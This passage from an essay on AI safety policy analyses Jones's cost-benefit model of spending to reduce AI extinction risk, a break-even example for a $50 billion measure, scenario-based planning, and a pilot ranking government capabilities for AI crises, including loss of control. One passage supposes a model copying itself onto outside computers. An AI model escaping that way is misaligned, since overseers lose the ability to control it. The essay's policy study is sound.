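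Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay notes that this confusion does not arise with asteroids, because astronomers can calculate the risk assuming nobody tries to deflect one. A survey about AI could ask for the 5 and the 1 separately, but respondents would still have to agree on what "without regulation" means, since companies already work to make their systems controllable so they can sell them.

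## AI safety policy and what can be decided without one probability

A government choosing an AI policy has to judge how much the policy would change the danger. It can use cost–benefit analysis, which multiplies the value of the possible loss by a stated probability to estimate how much prevention is worth. Or it can leave the probability unspecified and examine how a policy would perform in many different futures.

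### How much Jones would spend

The Stanford economist Charles Jones takes the first approach in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per head (about $85,000). Jones also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though he doubts that this was the ideal amount.

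His model assumes that people will develop AI whatever happens, and that it may cause extinction once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then, society can spend a share x of its income on lowering the risk, which becomes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 per cent, φ is a half, spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and future generations are given no weight. The table shows the optimal spending in Jones's model for the baseline case and when he changes one assumption at a time.

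| Assumption changed | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
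| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with random inputs, including an initial risk from 0 to 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of runs. It was zero in 33 per cent, mostly those where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 per cent. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put the right amount at 1 per cent of GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year.

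But the recommended amounts look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. This lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model measures income and spending over ten-year periods, but it sets the value of a person's remaining life at 180 times their annual consumption, which is only 18 times their ten-year consumption.

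Correcting this makes the value of life a tenth as large compared with income, so the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. The best level of spending in the model is then 15.8 per cent of GDP if the initial risk is 10 per cent, and 23.2 per cent if it is 20 per cent. At the baseline risk of 1 per cent, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best level is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only above about 2.4 per cent. The correction would also raise the share of random runs in which the best level is zero.

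This weakens Jones's claim that even a 1 per cent risk justifies very large spending, but not the case for measures that are more effective than his baseline assumes. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to people in the distant future. Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to have AI that is certain to be safe instead of risky AI, even if the risky AI has only a 1 per cent chance of having harmful goals from the start and a 1 per cent chance of being unable to correct them later. Their figure is the value of complete safety and does not show that spending could achieve it.

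### A break-even for a $50 billion measure

A government deciding on one measure needs less information than one setting a whole budget. As with the childhood vaccines, it only has to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold. Suppose a measure costs the United States $50 billion, and a catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans. At $10 million each, the loss is $3,300 trillion. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the measure and r is the fraction of the risk that the measure removes, it is worth the money when

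p × r × $3,300 trillion > $50 billion

or when p × r is more than about 1 in 66,000.

If the measure removes 5 per cent of the risk, its expected benefit exceeds its $50 billion cost once the risk is above about 0.03 per cent. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and a specialist who puts it at 20 per cent should both support it. If the measure removes only 0.05 per cent of the risk, the threshold rises to about 3 per cent, and only the specialist should support it. The table shows the expected benefit in billions of dollars.

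| Probability without the measure | Removes 0.05% of the risk | Removes 0.5% | Removes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.65 | 16.5 | 165 |
| 1% | 16.5 | 165 | 1,650 |
| 20% | 330 | 3,300 | 33,000 |

The sceptic and the specialist disagree about the measure only if it removes between about 0.008 and 1.5 per cent of the risk. Both should accept it if it removes more and reject it if it removes less. Finding out how much it removes could therefore settle their argument about the policy, even if their estimates of the risk still differed by a factor of 200.

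The effect of a measure is as hard to estimate as the risk, and a hundredfold error in r matters as much as the same error in p. In Jones's baseline, spending $50 billion (about 0.16 per cent of a year's GDP) would remove roughly 0.056 per cent of the risk, which is close to the less effective case in the example. But he cites no measurements for that reduction, and some measures could reduce the risk far more per dollar than the average.

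A measure could also raise the risk. If there is a 60 per cent chance that it lowers the risk by 5 per cent and a 40 per cent chance that it raises it by 5 per cent, the expected reduction is only 1 per cent. The threshold then rises to about 0.15 per cent, and the sceptic should oppose the measure. Economists disagree about whether slowing down would help. Jones mentions work showing that it can be best to delay a technology whose harms are irreversible, and other work suggesting that faster growth might get humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

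The example also leaves out people in other countries and future generations, who would lower the threshold if counted, and forgone benefits from AI, which would raise it. Suppose the measure also delays useful AI and so costs the country 1 per cent of a year's GDP, or $310 billion. The total cost is then $360 billion, and even if the measure removes 5 per cent of the risk, it is worth its cost only when the risk is above about 0.22 per cent, so the sceptic and the specialist disagree again. Jones's 2025 model leaves these benefits out because it takes AI development as given. In an earlier paper, he asked what risk people should accept in return for much faster growth, and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer.

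Nobody would have to pay the full $3,300 trillion, which is over a hundred times America's annual GDP. If the risk is 0.1 per cent and the measure removes 5 per cent of it, each American pays about $150 to lower their chance of death by 1 in 20,000, which is worth $500 at the usual value of a statistical life. Official safety rules routinely involve trade-offs of this size.

### Plans for several futures

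Governments that rank dangers by likelihood can miss the ones they know least about. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They add that even a correct ranking may not be enough. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a disease that, like Covid-19, people without symptoms could spread.

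In their April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of advanced AI to choose scenarios worth preparing for, much as military planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. They separate investments that help in almost any future from policies that make sense only under certain assumptions. The investments include government expertise, independent testing of AI systems, monitoring and international forums. The policies include strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if powerful AI will come soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it will not.

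Sarma and colleagues also match the timing of each policy to a different kind of evidence. Security measures should take effect when an AI system first demonstrates a dangerous ability, even if it has not been released. Help for workers can mostly wait for visible changes in jobs and wages, although governments need to set up retraining and benefit systems beforehand. This advice seems sensible, but Sarma and colleagues reviewed existing work and did not calculate how any policy would perform across their scenarios.

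*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) starts from what happens when prevention fails. AI companies' safety policies specify which dangerous capabilities will trigger stronger safeguards, but include little about how a company would work with governments, cloud providers or other companies in an emergency. For example, it is unclear who would do what if a model copied itself onto outside computers but then failed to improve itself.

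Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios, where companies and agencies would state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and some participants might post a bond they would lose if they failed to act. None of this would require them to agree on how likely any scenario is. The argument for sharing plans draws on experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When players did not know the threshold for disaster, cooperation collapsed, partly because nobody could count on the others. Mengesha recommends testing strategies across hundreds of plausible futures but does not run such a test.

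*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) likewise offers public bodies a framework meant to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. It combines monitoring, controls that tighten automatically if certain capabilities or incidents appear, and reviews every three or six months. Xavier says nobody has tested it. Other proposals, also not yet carried out, would test AI policies against tens of thousands of computer-generated futures.

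The California water agency could test its plan because it had a computer model linking rainfall and recycling to costs. An equivalent study of AI would need a model of how testing requirements or access limits change the chance of catastrophe. Analysts could leave that effect uncertain and try many values, as in the $50 billion example. The measure fails in three of the nine cases there because the risk, the effect or both are too small, which shows what someone has to believe about the risk and the effect to support the measure.

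### A pilot test of government capabilities

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues comes closest to a quantitative test. It covers 28 crisis scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. To get a varied set, the team combined opposites within each group, such as deliberate and accidental harm, and did not weight the scenarios by likelihood. They also listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, such as shutting down a deployed AI system or organising joint action with other countries.

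For each capability and scenario, raters asked whether the capability was relevant, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then scored its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with no more than two ratings of each.

Next, the team ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. One rule favoured capabilities that would help in the most scenarios without serious side effects, and another considered only the seven scenarios that threatened humanity's existence. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. The team suggests that, if this result holds up, governments could start preparing before they agree on probabilities or on how much risk to accept.

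The rules overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the five set the minimum effectiveness score at 2. Two of these differ only in how strictly they limit side effects, and the other two are identical except that one covers only the worst scenarios. The fifth rule requires the top effectiveness score and produces a different ranking. Mobilising institutions meets this rule in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use meets it in 32 per cent, more than any other capability. Whether a government should prioritise coordination or containment therefore depends on whether it wants measures that often help a little or measures that can stop a crisis.

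As with the climate policies, the result depends on which scenarios the team listed. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and mention a US government list of 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. More fundamentally, the scores are the team's own judgments of what would work, so the pilot can show whether the priorities change with the decision rule but not whether any of the capabilities would prevent a catastrophe.

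### Costs, worst cases and late warnings

Preparing for the worst can cost too much, as it can when climate policy follows the maximin rule. Sarma and colleagues point out that a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution if the argument is taken far enough. Regulation can also favour large companies over start-ups, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research whose value will then never be known.

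Supporters can reply that much of what they recommend would cost little. Mengesha and colleagues suggest deciding now which institution would lead the response to each kind of crisis, and checking whether officials already have working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps are inexpensive enough for a sceptic to support. The same reply doesn't work for a long pause in AI development, which could cost so much that people who disagree about the risk would also disagree about the policy.

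Cheap, widely useful measures may also fail in the futures that matter most. A plan that helps in 25 mild crises but fails in three that would end humanity could score well if analysts only count successes. In some of the pilot's loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary and irreplaceable. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, all 12 would work only 28 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent each, all 12 would work 89 per cent of the time.

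One answer is to look at the worst cases separately. When Mengesha and colleagues did this, the capabilities needed only in the existential scenarios were all ways to contain computing power, AI models, deployed systems or infrastructure. A government could pay for these as insurance, but how much it should pay would still depend on how likely those scenarios are and how well the measures would work.

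The most serious objection to adaptive plans is that the warning may come too late. Suppose the government can either spend $50 billion now on the measure that removes 5 per cent of the risk, or spend $5 billion on monitoring and pay the $50 billion only if a warning appears. Ignoring false alarms, the sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent should prefer to wait if a real danger has at least a 73 per cent chance of giving a warning in time. The specialist who puts it at 20 per cent should wait only if that chance is at least about 99.9 per cent. So they may disagree about when to pay for the measure even though they agree on the measure itself.

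A warning also has to lead to action. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials reconsider their assumptions if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. But they are wary of calling such signs trip wires, because AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones without much change in policy. Mengesha adds that false alarms damage trust and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed warnings let harm build up. Kolt and colleagues note that even laws designed to adapt may not specify what evidence should change them. For instance, it is unclear what evidence would lead the European Union to add an AI system to its list of high-risk uses or remove one.

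Kolt and colleagues do not think this vagueness is always a fault, since no rule can foresee every case. They recommend giving regulators the power and resources to act early and on a large scale, then letting them adjust as they learn more. Sarma and colleagues concede that if the forecasts with the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations they propose will not be ready in time, so they would start immediately with whatever governments can do quickly. The risk of running out of time is a good reason to name a lead agency this month, but it does not help a government decide whether to restrict AI before any warning appears.
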